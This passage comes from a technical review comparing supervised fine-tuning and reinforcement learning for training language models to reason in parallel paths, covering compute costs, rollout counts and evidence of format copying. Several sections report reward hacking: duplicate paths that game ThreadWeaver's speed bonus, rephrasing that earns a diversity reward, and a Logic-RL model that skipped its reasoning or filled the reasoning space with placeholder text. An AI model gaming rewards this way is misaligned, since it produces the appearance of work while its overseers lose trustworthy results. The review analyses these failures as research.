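If the chains averaged 10,000 tokens and Gemini wrote out the whole chain at every step, one attempt at all 1,000 examples would take roughly 50 million tokens, and three attempts at each would take roughly 150 million.

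For ThreadWeaver, Lian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve about 53,000 problems once each, and 68.1% of its trajectories had a right answer and a valid structure. GPT-5 then rewrote a sample of 1,000 of these, and 959 passed the checks, a yield of 95.9%. Those 959 examples cover only 1.8% of the original problems because they never tried to rewrite most of the solutions.

The second round of examples had a much lower yield. The model attempted the full set of 53,291 problems again, and the researchers kept 17,491 trajectories, or 32.8% if it attempted each problem once. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of such filtering. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) to write a token. If it needs $R$ attempts of $D$ tokens each to produce one acceptable trajectory, that trajectory costs

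$$2RND.$$

At a yield of 32.8%, $R$ is about 3.05, so ThreadWeaver used about $6.1ND$ FLOPs to produce each self-generated example, roughly the same as the $6ND$ needed to train on it once. The true production figure was probably somewhat higher, because trajectories that hit the token limit are long and often fail the format check.

Parallel-R1's examples were cheaper, because they needed only a single prompt and no rewriting, but that prompt worked only on easy problems.

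### Counting the rollouts

Papers on RL often give the number of updates, the batch size and the number of rollouts per question, but not the total number of rollouts. The total can be calculated from these figures, but some teams measure batch size in questions and others in rollouts, which can change the result by a factor of eight. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) notes this ambiguity in an earlier recipe that its experiments follow.

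The reported number of updates shows that Parallel-R1's batch size counts questions rather than rollouts. In the first RL stage, Zheng and colleagues made five passes through GSM8K with a batch size of 1,024 and five rollouts per question, which took 35 updates. The 7,472 problems fill seven complete batches of 1,024 questions, so five passes take 35 updates. If the batch size had counted rollouts, five passes would have taken about 180.

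The total for both RL stages is therefore

$$35 \times 1{,}024 \times 5 + 300 \times 512 \times 8 = 1{,}408{,}000.$$

This assumes that the second stage, which ran in the same software, also counted questions.

ThreadWeaver reports its batch size in rollouts rather than questions. According to an appendix, each batch of 128 consists of 16 questions with 8 rollouts each, so 350 updates used 44,800 rollouts. If 128 were the number of questions, the total would be about 358,000.

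| | Trajectories sampled to make examples | Examples processed in SFT | RL rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse | Used 1,000 existing chains | About 8,000 | 0 |
| Parallel-R1-Seen | About 7,500 | About 7,400 | 1,408,000 |
| ThreadWeaver | About 107,000 | About 25,000 | 44,800 |

The SFT column counts an example again each time training returns to it.

Parallel-R1 used about 190 times as many trajectories in RL as in SFT. ThreadWeaver, by contrast, sampled more than twice as many trajectories to make its SFT examples as it did during RL.

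The trajectories also differ in length. ThreadWeaver's training examples average about 11,000 tokens, and at that length its 44,800 rollouts would contain about 500 million tokens. Parallel-R1 caps each response at 3,000 tokens, so its rollouts contain at most 4.2 billion tokens. Even at an average of 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 1.4 billion, over nine times the estimate for Gemini's rewriting.

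Parallel-R1's RL involved much more text than the pipeline its developers criticise. The difference in price is harder to judge, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost certainly far larger than Parallel-R1's 4B model, so each Gemini token costs much more.

### Why rollouts dominate the cost of RL

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives standard estimates of the compute each method uses. SFT takes about $6N$ FLOPs per token to compute the model's predictions and its weight updates. GRPO takes about $10N$: $2N$ to generate the token, $2N$ to calculate its probability under a reference model, and $6N$ to update the weights.

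For a model with 8 billion parameters and a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, SFT on one example takes about $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs. GRPO with eight rollouts of the same length takes about $6.4 \times 10^{15}$, or 13 times as much, because it processes eight times as many tokens and uses about 1.7 times as much compute on each.

Some recipes need less computation. *Native Parallel Reasoner* updates the model only on rollouts it has just produced, so it doesn't have to recalculate their probabilities under an earlier version of the model. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts that calculation as $2N$, and by that count skipping it saves a fifth of the arithmetic.

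Writing the rollouts accounts for only $2N$ of the $10N$, but it usually takes most of the time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the bottleneck. In SFT, the whole example already exists, so a GPU can process all its tokens at once. During a rollout, the model has to write the tokens in order. The GPU must reread the model's weights from memory at each step, so it spends much of its time moving data instead of calculating.

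Running many rollouts together reduces the memory traffic per rollout, because each read of the weights serves all of them. But Yang and colleagues found that memory traffic still limited Multiverse's speed with 128 requests running together. Estimates in FLOPs therefore tend to understate the GPU-hours that RL needs.

Checking answers adds little compute in mathematics, where a program only has to compare two expressions, but more when another model has to judge them. Besta and colleagues note that a model which scores whole answers processes each rollout once, while one that scores individual steps may have to run many times per rollout. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for this feedback separately from the compute for rollouts and updates. In its experiments, the best way to divide a fixed compute budget among the three depended on the model's size,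 the size of the budget and the type of reward.

RL also takes more compute to tune. A developer can reuse the same SFT examples for every new setting, but each new RL run needs its own rollouts. Chaudhry sampled one set of solutions from an untrained model and used it for all the SFT runs, including 27 that only tested settings. Parallel-R1 compared three reward schemes, each of which would have needed another 1.2 million rollouts if run for the full 300 updates.

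### What parallel paths add

Parallel paths make rollouts faster but complicate the software that generates them. A merge can't begin until the longest path ends. If three paths take 500 tokens each and a fourth takes 2,000, the first three finish 1,500 steps before the merge can begin.

This wait doesn't have to waste much computation. Multiverse's inference engine, the software that runs the model, frees a finished path's resources while the path waits, so the GPU can work on other questions. The delay matters more near the end of an RL batch, because few other questions remain and the update usually can't start until the last rollout is complete.

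Memory is harder to manage when a model reasons in parallel. As the model writes, the inference engine stores the results of its attention calculations for every earlier token to avoid repeating them. Parallel paths all need the stored results for the question and the text before the split. A good engine keeps one shared copy, but it must then track which paths still need it before freeing the space.

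The team behind *Native Parallel Reasoner* built on Multiverse's engine and found that it became unreliable under the load of large-scale RL. They made four repairs:

- When memory ran short, the engine sometimes freed the same shared block more than once. This could corrupt the text a path depended on, and it happened more often with more paths. The new engine clears the stored results and reallocates the memory before usage exceeds the limit.
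- The engine counted only the longest path towards the token limit. Four paths of 5,000 tokens would count as 5,000, although they take up 20,000. The new engine counts every path.
- Some unusual arrangements of paths left the engine in a state its code didn't cover. A quick format check now runs before each split.
- Paths tended to repeat themselves. The new engine slightly lowers the probability of repeated tokens inside a path, but not in the plans or merges.

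The researchers describe these repairs as essential. An engine fault spoils one answer when the model is serving a user, but in RL it produces a rollout that the model would not have written from an intact context, and the model then learns from that rollout. Yang and colleagues had said that adding RL to Multiverse would require a more robust engine.

SFT avoids this problem during training because the model doesn't generate anything. But anyone who wants the finished model to run its paths in parallel will still need suitable software.

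ThreadWeaver needs much less special software, because it sends its paths to an ordinary engine as separate requests. However, this takes more requests and repeats some work, because the engine has to reprocess the text of every path but the first when the main trajectory resumes. Lian and colleagues found that neither became a bottleneck, partly because processing existing text is much faster than writing it.

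### When SFT is the larger expense

SFT can cost more than RL if it uses enough data. The share of each method in the total varies widely between projects.

*mSFT* (2026) estimates that SFT accounted for only about 3% of the computation in the post-training of OLMo 2, a family of open models, with preference training and RL taking the rest. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger share for SFT. For a 7B mathematics model, three passes of SFT over 46,000 examples took $2.43 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, and 50 steps of RL took $1.20 \times 10^{19}$. SFT therefore made up two-thirds of the total, although the paper describes it as needing little compute relative to RL. The RL stage could be short because SFT gave the model a strong start and most of the benefit of RL came early.

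*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, is a much larger example. Its SFT ran for about 13 days on 64 nodes (servers that each hold several GPUs), or about 832 node-days. This stage used the most compute of those its developers could account for.

These projects used SFT to teach reasoning and other abilities, whereas Multiverse used 1,000 examples to adapt a model to a format and a longer style of reasoning. A small amount of SFT is therefore more likely to be enough when the model already has most of the ability it needs.

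### Who pays for the teacher

The dispute over cost is largely about whether to count the teacher's training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 contains the best-known comparison. The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with RL for over 10,000 steps and another with SFT alone, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help. The table gives pass@1.

| | RL on the 32B model | SFT on R1's examples |
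|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

SFT gave the better model on every benchmark, and DeepSeek considered it more economical. But R1, like the teachers in Qwen's comparison, got much of its ability from RL, so the SFT model was learning from the results of RL on a much larger model.

DeepSeek later published the cost of that earlier training. Training R1-Zero, an experimental model that used RL without SFT, took 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating SFT data took 5,000 and training R1 took 41,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to \$294,000 at \$2 per hour. This excludes training R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million GPU-hours.

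Multiverse's 24 GPU-hours are about 0.02% of R1's 147,000, though this comparison is rough because the two projects used different GPUs. The 24 GPU-hours cover the transfer of a reasoning ability that already existed, and leave out the compute used to develop it. Still, it would be unfair to attribute all of R1's training to Multiverse, since DeepSeek built R1 as a product and many other projects have learned from its output.

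The distinction matters most for frontier developers, who may have no stronger model to learn from. A university group with access to R1's published solutions doesn't have to pay the earlier expense again, so its alternative to RL on a small model is training on examples that are almost free.

### Comparisons on equal budgets

Several studies from 2026 compare training methods that use equal resources. None of them uses parallel trajectories, but they help separate the resources a teacher requires from those a training method requires.

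Chaudhry compared SFT and RL without a stronger teacher. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and give a single result, such as a count or a sum. For SFT, an untrained 4B model produced 192 solutions to each of 100 problems, 19,200 in total, and the correct ones were used for training. GRPO trained the same model on the same problems with the same number of samples, but drew them from the model as it improved.

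After training on easy problems, the GRPO model scored 74.3% on new test problems and the SFT model scored 65.9%. After training on a mixture of difficulties, the GRPO model scored 78.8% and the SFT model 69.6%. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so SFT made little difference.

On the easy problems, SFT even needed more computation than GRPO. It processed 47.2 million tokens in training, while GRPO processed 12.4 million. At $6N$ operations per token for SFT and $10N$ for GRPO, SFT used over twice as much arithmetic, not counting the sampling of its solutions. Training repeatedly on similar correct answers was a poor use of computation here, though the experiment covers only one synthetic task and one base model.

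When a teacher is available, SFT can need less computation than RL. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained models to answer questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. SFT on steps from a teacher raised accuracy from 45.8% to 50.4% in 0.37 node-hours. GRPO needed 1.67 node-hours, about 4.5 times as much, to pass that score. After 0.37 node-hours, it had raised accuracy by less than a point. The SFT figure almost certainly excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

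*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) proposes having a teacher guide the student during RL and then withdrawing that guidance. Its comparison allows each method as many GPU-hours as 150 ordinary GRPO updates would use, including any spent training the teacher. On three tasks in which a model acts in a simulated environment, the guided models had success rates 13 to 18 percentage points higher than plain GRPO. On a household task, the student succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with 74.4% for its teacher.

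A teacher can therefore be worth using even when the developer has to train it first. The result doesn't directly support SFT, because the student still learned through RL, and the figures are success rates during training.

### When each method is cheaper

For a developer with little compute and a good supply of examples, SFT usually needs less compute than RL. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a simplified mathematical model of training. In that model, SFT alone did better than RL alone when compute was scarce, because RL made little progress for a long time at first. With more compute, RL alone did better because it avoided errors in the SFT examples. Using both did best wherever compute was limited.

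RL's cost advantage depends on having an automatic answer checker. In competition mathematics, a developer needs only problems with known answers, and the model generates the solutions. For open-ended work such as writing a report, RL needs a separate model to judge each attempt. SFT on a teacher's text doesn't need this judge, though someone may still have to check the text's quality. Self-distillation, like RL, needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

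If no suitable teacher exists, the number of models to be trained becomes important. Suppose that training a teacher costs $T$, that making examples and fine-tuning costs $S$ for each student, and that RL would cost $R$ for each student. If both methods give equally good students, training the teacher first is cheaper for $n$ students when

$$T + nS < nR, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{T}{R - S}.$$

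If training the teacher takes 147,000 GPU-hours, which is DeepSeek's figure, and training each student takes 2,000 GPU-hours with SFT or 20,000 with RL, then SFT uses less compute in total, including the teacher, for nine or more students. If another company has already released a suitable teacher, $T$ is zero for the developer and SFT uses less compute from the first student.

Training a teacher just to copy it makes little sense for a single model in a single field. Liu and colleagues point out that using on-policy distillation to copy a model's RL-trained version back into the original model takes very little compute, but that the RL run has already produced the model the developer wanted.

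## Whether the trained model reasons in parallel or copies the format

Zheng and colleagues' second objection to SFT is that the model learns what parallel reasoning looks like and little else. Earlier work on imitating ChatGPT raised a similar concern. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On automatic tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples barely covered. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

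That experiment used fairly short answers to general requests. SFT on long worked solutions has since produced gains, such as Multiverse's rise of almost 40 points on AIME24, so imitation can teach more than style. But the crowd workers' ratings are still a good reason not to judge a model by the layout of its output.

### Signs of copying

Four signs would suggest that a model has mostly learned the format:

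- It writes parallel blocks but is no more accurate than a sequential model with similar training.
- Its paths repeat one another.
- Its merges ignore the paths. A researcher could check this by replacing one path with different text and seeing whether the merge changes.
- It fails when someone slightly changes a problem that it can solve.

None of these is conclusive alone, because a system built for speed doesn't need to improve accuracy, repeating a calculation in two paths can catch an error, and a merge should ignore a path that went wrong.

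An answer published in *Native Parallel Reasoner* shows how mixed the signs can be. The problem asks for the domain of

$$f(x) = \frac{2-x}{\log(2 - \log(x-2))},$$

with logarithms to base 10. The inner logarithm needs $x > 2$, the outer one needs $x < 102$, and the denominator is zero at $x = 12$, so the domain is every number between 2 and 102 except 12. NPR opened three paths. The researchers present this as a problem divided into subproblems, but the three plans describe almost the same job, which is to find where the logarithms exist and the denominator isn't zero. Two paths correctly excluded 12, while the third decided that there was no need to. The merge went through the conditions again and gave the right answer. The paths were largely redundant, then, but the merge did settle a disagreement between them (as a majority vote would have done).

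### How errors could grow in copied text

There is also a theoretical argument that imitation should fail on long texts. It starts from exposure bias, the problem Thinking Machines Lab raised. A student trained on a teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists exposure bias among the built-in weaknesses of plain SFT, along with overfitting and limited generalisation. The survey doesn't treat these weaknesses as fatal, because it maintains that predicting long chains of thought forces a model to capture how problems are really solved.

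Ross and Bagnell gave the classic analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the model departs from its teacher at any given token, as long as the text so far is the teacher's. In the worst case, everything after the first departure is wrong. A departure at token $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ tokens then spoils $T - t + 1$ of them, so the expected damage is at most

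$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2.$$

The bound grows with the square of the trajectory's length. Suppose a model departs from its teacher once per 10,000 tokens. It gets through 1,000 tokens without a departure about 90% of the time, but through 10,000 tokens only about 37% of the time, since $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. In the worst case, it gets about 48 tokens wrong on average in a 1,000-token trajectory and about 187, nearly four times as many, in a 2,000-token one.

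How splitting the reasoning changes this calculation depends on the kind of parallelism. If 2,000 shared tokens are sound and are followed by four isolated paths of 2,000 tokens each, each path stays on course about 82% of the time. If the paths are competing attempts, all four go wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If each path does a necessary part of the job, all four must stay on course, which happens about 45% of the time, the same as for a single chain of 8,000 tokens. Both figures assume that the paths go wrong independently, which is much less likely if they all repeat the same reasoning.

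The worst case is also too pessimistic for this kind of text. A departure may be a harmless change of wording, and long chains of thought often contain false starts followed by corrections, so the model learns some recovery from the examples.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) make a more fundamental reply in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They analyse imitation with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses and measure the error over whole trajectories. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they show that the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most a constant times

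$$R\,\frac{\log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that one trajectory can earn, $n$ is the number of examples, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the student could learn. The length $T$ doesn't appear. This is compatible with the 37% in the example, because the departure rate isn't fixed. If the same parameters produce every token, a longer example gives the student more practice at the same skill, so $\epsilon$ should fall as the training trajectories get longer.

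SFT on reasoning meets only some of the result's conditions. The total reward mustn't grow with length, which holds when a right answer earns 1 point. The range of policies mustn't grow with length either, which is plausible because a language model uses the same weights at every step. But the student must also be able to match the teacher exactly, and a small model probably can't do everything that DeepSeek-R1 does. If the teacher samples its text at random, the guarantee is also weaker, because the error bound then generally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. With billions of parameters and a thousand examples, the bound is too loose to predict much anyway. The theory therefore doesn't show that SFT must fail on long trajectories, and experiments have to settle whether it does.

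### What models know before parallel training

Yang and colleagues found that models with no parallel training seldom write explicit parallel blocks when asked to. They also tested whether a model's internal states show that a parallelisable stretch is about to begin.

They labelled the tokens just before each such stretch as positive examples and all other tokens as negative. They trained a small two-layer network to distinguish the two groups using the tokens' final-layer states from three reasoning models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. The network did about as well as random guessing.

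This makes it reasonable to suspect that the trained model copies the format. If a model has no internal signal for where its reasoning could divide, training on a thousand examples would have to create one, and might instead teach the model to put markers after certain phrases. But the test is limited because a model's final layer mostly serves to choose the next token, so information about the structure of the reasoning might sit in earlier layers. The model's next few steps may also not be determined at that point, in which case there would be nothing to find.

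When a prompt described the format, Zheng and colleagues' 8B model produced valid parallel trajectories for most grade-school problems but for none of the harder ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the model only before training, so neither of their tests can show what SFT adds. Repeating the classifier test on Multiverse-32B wouldn't show whether that model reasons in parallel or copies the format. It writes a marker wherever it splits, so its internal states would predict the splits almost by definition. A more useful test would be whether the trained model splits where an independent judge finds steps that don't depend on one another.

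### Why a high parallel ratio proves little

*Native Parallel Reasoner* uses the parallel ratio, the share of answers that contain parallel paths, as evidence of genuine parallel reasoning. Multiverse-32B's ratio was 45.8% on ZebraLogic's logic-grid puzzles, 62.9% on AIME24 and 76.0% on MATH-500, while NPR's was 100% on all eight benchmarks. The researchers conclude that NPR reasons in parallel by default, and that Multiverse's gradual shift from sequential to parallel training examples left it with an inconsistent grasp of parallel reasoning.

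The ratio measures whether a model uses the format, which a model that merely copies the format would also do. NPR had little opportunity to use any other format. Its first stage penalised answers that broke the format, its self-distillation kept only answers in a valid format, and its last stage discarded malformed rollouts before they could affect training. A block can also satisfy the format without any parallel reasoning. In the researchers' own template, the second block has one plan and one path, so that path has nothing to run in parallel with.

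Multiverse's lower ratio on logic puzzles may be appropriate, because each deduction in a logic-grid puzzle often depends on the previous one, which should leave fewer good places to split. Splitting on every problem would not be evidence that a model has learned when splitting helps.

Other results also show that using the parallel format more does not always come with higher accuracy. Parallel-R1's ratio was 95.6% after SFT, when its accuracy was low, and fell sharply as RL made it more accurate. RL also raised ThreadWeaver's accuracy while the share of trajectories with properly closed blocks fell. The clearest case of the first sign is the 4B model from which NPR was trained. After SFT on Multiverse's data, it learned the format but lost 13.6 points of accuracy on average. NPR itself beat sequential RL on all eight benchmarks, which is much stronger evidence for its method than its ratio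 of 100%.

### Corrupting the content or the structure

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that Multiverse started from, on long chains of thought and then damaged the training examples in different ways. The experiment used sequential reasoning, but it shows more directly what a model learns from its examples.

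Corrupting the content of the training examples had little effect on accuracy, but shuffling the reasoning steps had a larger effect. Training on solutions with wrong final answers instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. Randomly changing half of the numbers in the examples lowered AIME24 accuracy by 3.3 points, or one problem. Removing words associated with reflection also had little effect. Shuffling about two-thirds of the steps lowered AIME24 accuracy by 13.3 points, or four problems.

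Critics of SFT can take this as proof that the model learns form and not substance, since it can't have been learning mathematics from the examples if wrong arithmetic in them hardly affected it. But supporters never claimed that a thousand or so examples teach mathematics. They think the model already has the knowledge and needs to learn how to organise a long solution, and the experiment fits that view. Yu and colleagues cite a related finding that chains of thought paraphrased by a language model, even with errors in them, could be better training material than ones constructed by hand.

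"Structure" here includes the logical order of the steps as well as the format. A shuffled solution contains the same sentences in the same style, but its steps no longer follow from one another. The model evidently learned something about which step should come next, which is part of reasoning.

The experiment doesn't transfer directly to parallel trajectories, because the order of the paths shouldn't matter there. The equivalent would be to keep every marker and plan but swap the paths between problems, so that each merge follows unrelated paths. If SFT on these examples worked nearly as well as on intact ones, the model would be learning little from the connection between the paths and the merge.

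### Repeated paths after reinforcement learning

If imitation caused superficial reasoning, RL should reduce it, because RL rewards results rather than resemblance to an example. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* describes a test of this on a reproduction of Parallel-R1. After 200 RL updates, the researchers collected 1,156 parallel blocks, each with two complete paths, from the model's answers to AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and MATH problems. GPT-5-mini then compared the two paths in each block on five points, including the approach, the mathematical technique and the overall strategy.

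The similarity score was at least 0.9 for 61.81% of the pairs of paths. In many pairs, the second path was in effect a paraphrase of the first. In one example, both paths arrive at a probability of 1/8 from the same observation about how vertices line up.

The researchers reviewed the judge's explanations by hand, but they acknowledge that the figure depends on how the comparison was set up. It was also measured at only one point in training. Without the same measurement from before RL, we can't tell whether RL made the paths converge or merely failed to separate them. The cold start used grade-school problems, many of which have one obvious method, so the model could well have learned to repeat paths at that stage.

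The researchers blame RL for making the paths alike. They argue that the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't encourage paths to differ. All the paths come from the same model, and training strengthens whichever line of reasoning most reliably leads to a right answer, so over time every path should settle on that line.

This argument is incomplete, because outcome rewards can favour variety too. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, and nothing in a problem indicates which one will work. Two paths that both use A succeed 60% of the time. If each path instead picks a method at random with equal chances, half of the blocks will contain both methods and will always succeed if the merge can recognise the right answer, which raises the overall success rate to 75%. RL should push towards that mixture, so paths ought to converge only when one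 method dominates or when the merge can't use a disagreement. The paper is more cautious in its appendix than in its main text, and states there that the analysis doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable.

### A bonus for different openings

To separate the paths, the researchers added a small bonus to the reward. For a block with two paths, the full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{diverse}},$$

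where $r_{\text{diverse}}$ is 1 if the paths begin with different tokens and 0 if they begin with the same one. A right answer whose paths open with "First" and "Alternatively" earns 1.3, while one whose paths both open with "First" earns 1.2. The bonuses apply in only two of every ten updates, and the other eight reward correctness alone.

The wording differed much more between the new paths. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard distance, the share of distinct words across two texts that appear in only one of them. The average distance between paths rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5-mini also rated the new paths as more varied on all five points.

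Accuracy changed much less. The paper's overall average, which mixes pass@1 and pass@16 scores, rose from 49.3% to 51.3%. Nearly half of that gain comes from a pass@16 of 43.3% on AIME24, which another table in the paper gives as 40.2%. With the lower figure, the gain would be 1.5 points instead of 1.9. The researchers also chose this version of the bonus from seven they compared on the same benchmarks. All seven beat the model without a bonus, by an average of 1.1 points, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the method adds.

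The next table compares some of these versions. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is pass@1.

| Bonus for | Parallel ratio, AIME24 | Accuracy, AIME24 | Parallel ratio, AIME25 | Accuracy, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.1 | 16.5 | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| A different first token | 61.7 | 18.1 | 60.4 | 18.5 |
| Any difference in the first two tokens | 77.7 | 16.7 | 75.0 | 17.9 |
| The share of the first four tokens that differ | 55.2 | 17.3 | 52.9 | 20.8 |

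The version that used parallel paths most often was close to the least accurate on both exams. Differences of a point or two mean little on 30 problems, but these results give no sign that using parallel paths more often improves accuracy.

When the researchers used the Jaccard distance itself as the reward, which favours different wording throughout the paths, the overall average fell to 47.8%, lower than with no bonus. A model can earn this reward by rephrasing the same idea. That is perhaps the clearest case of copying the appearance of parallel reasoning, and RL would be the cause.

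The paper's case study is also less favourable to the bonus than the researchers suggest. The problem is to count the complex numbers that satisfy $z^5 = \bar{z}$, where $\bar{z}$ is the conjugate of $z$. Writing $z = re^{i\theta}$ gives $r^5 = r$, so $r$ is 0 or 1. For $r = 1$, $6\theta$ must be a multiple of $2\pi$, which gives six solutions, and $z = 0$ brings the total to seven.

The reproduced Parallel-R1 mistakenly changed $6\theta$ to $7\theta$ before it opened any paths, and counted eight solutions. Both paths repeated the error, and the model wrote in its summary that all paths confirmed the answer. Isolating the paths from each other wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the text they shared.

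The model trained with the bonus got the right answer, but its two paths only solved $r^5 = r$, once by factoring and once with a remark about the unit circle. The model did the decisive step, working out the angles, in the main text after the merge. The variety of the paths therefore didn't produce the better solution.

### What a speed bonus could reward

A bonus for parallelism creates a different incentive, which is to duplicate work. ThreadWeaver adds up to 0.2 to the reward for a correct answer, depending on the share of tokens that lie outside the longest sequence. A solution with 4,000 shared tokens and a single path of 6,000 earns no bonus, because nothing runs in parallel. If the model adds a second path that duplicates the first, the total rises to 16,000 tokens while the longest sequence stays at 10,000. The share is then 0.375 and the bonus is 0.1875, almost the maximum, although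 the answer arrives no sooner and takes 60% more tokens.

Lian and colleagues discuss this kind of reward hacking and report no clear evidence of it. They credit the small bonus, a limit of 40,000 tokens on each trajectory, and the SFT examples, which taught the model to split its reasoning sensibly before RL began. They also considered penalising latency directly. That would remove the benefit of duplicate paths, but it is hard to balance against correctness and could count against the model on problems that need long reasoning.

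Some redundancy remains. ThreadWeaver generated more total tokens than the sequential model on five of the six benchmarks, such as 21,100 versus 19,400 on AIME24. Its plans account for part of the increase, and the researchers also mention repetition between paths, since each is generated without access to the others.

In one clear published failure, the model was asked how many zeros 42! ends with. It planned to count the factors of 5 on one path and test the counting method on smaller factorials on the other, but both paths did both jobs. The answer, 9, was correct, so the reward for correctness gave the model no incentive to divide the work as planned.

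Another of their examples looks like real parallel reasoning. Given two acute angles whose sines are 0.4 and 0.5, the model had to multiply the sine of their sum by the sine of their difference (larger minus smaller). One path looked for a useful identity while the other estimated the value numerically as about 0.09. In a second block, one path used the identity to get exactly 0.09 and the other checked it against a fresh numerical estimate, so an error in the algebra would probably have shown up as a mismatch. The two examples show that the same training can produce both behaviours, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show which is more typical.

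### Changing the puzzle slightly

The remaining sign of copying is failure on altered problems. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The reasoning was sequential, but the study compared SFT and RL on the same type of puzzle.

In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The researchers altered puzzles either by reordering the statements, which leaves the answer the same, or by replacing a statement. If Zoey instead says that at least one of them is a knight, both are knaves, and a model that has memorised the original answer will wrongly call Oliver a knight.

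Their memorisation score for a model $f$ on its training puzzles $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\text{LiMem}(f; \mathcal{D}) = \text{Acc}(f; \mathcal{D}) \cdot \big(1 - \text{CR}(f; \mathcal{D})\big),$$

where Acc is the share of training puzzles that the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 80% of its training puzzles but only three-quarters of those survive the change, the score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A model that solves nothing also scores zero, so the score only means something alongside accuracy on new puzzles.

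Xie and colleagues plot their results over the course of training. With SFT, accuracy on new puzzles rose slightly while the memorisation score climbed quickly. With RL, accuracy on new puzzles rose much further, and the memorisation score barely increased and sometimes fell. They conclude that SFT mainly taught the model the form of the answers.

The SFT arm was weak, though, because its training solutions came from the untrained model itself rather than a teacher. The researchers sampled solutions from that model and kept the shortest correct one for each puzzle. The model solved 40% of puzzles with three characters and 2% of those with seven, so it could supply few sound solutions to the harder puzzles. Puzzles with three characters have only eight possible answers, so the shortest correct response may sometimes be a lucky guess with hardly any reasoning. A model trained on such responses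 would be expected to memorise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about SFT on careful solutions from a strong model, which Multiverse used.

In the same project, RL also produced formatting without real reasoning. Under the early reward rules, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the space for reasoning with the question or a phrase such as "thinking process here". The researchers had to tighten the rules several times, for instance by requiring each marker to appear exactly once and in the right order.

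They also found that words associated with careful reasoning don't reliably indicate it. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" received higher rewards than those without, but responses containing "recheck" received lower ones, as did those containing "reevaluate" without the hyphen. That spelling almost never appeared, so its result may be noise, but it is hard to see how a hyphen could improve the reasoning.

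## Which method transfers better to unfamiliar tasks

Zheng and colleagues' third criticism of SFT is that what it teaches transfers poorly to new problems. Most of the evidence comes from models that reason in a single sequence, so it applies to parallel trajectories only under some conditions. A parallel reasoner also has to decide where to split its reasoning, which the sequential experiments don't test. RL is usually thought to transfer better because it keeps a model close to its starting point, but most parallel reasoners first go through SFT to learn the markers, which moves them away from the original model before RL begins. RL's advantage should therefore carry over to parallel reasoning only if this initial SFT does little damage.

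A few results involve parallel trajectories. SPRINT trained on competition mathematics with SFT alone, and on Countdown and GPQA-Diamond it was at least as accurate as a model trained on sequential versions of the same solutions. NPR also trained on mathematics, and its score on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles fell after SFT, then rose slightly above its starting level after RL. That fits much of the research on sequential reasoning, where SFT often makes a model lose some of its other abilities and RL mostly doesn't.

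### A card game with changed rules

The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025). It trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on a card game and a navigation task, and then changed the rules.

In the game, the model gets four playing cards and must make 24, using each card's number exactly once. During training, J, Q and K all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. With Q as 10, the cards Q, 6, 4 and 2 give 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 = 24. With Q as 12, the same expression gives 26, so the model has to find another, such as 12 + 6 + 4 + 2.

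In the navigation task, the model follows written instructions through city streets. It learned to choose compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly right".

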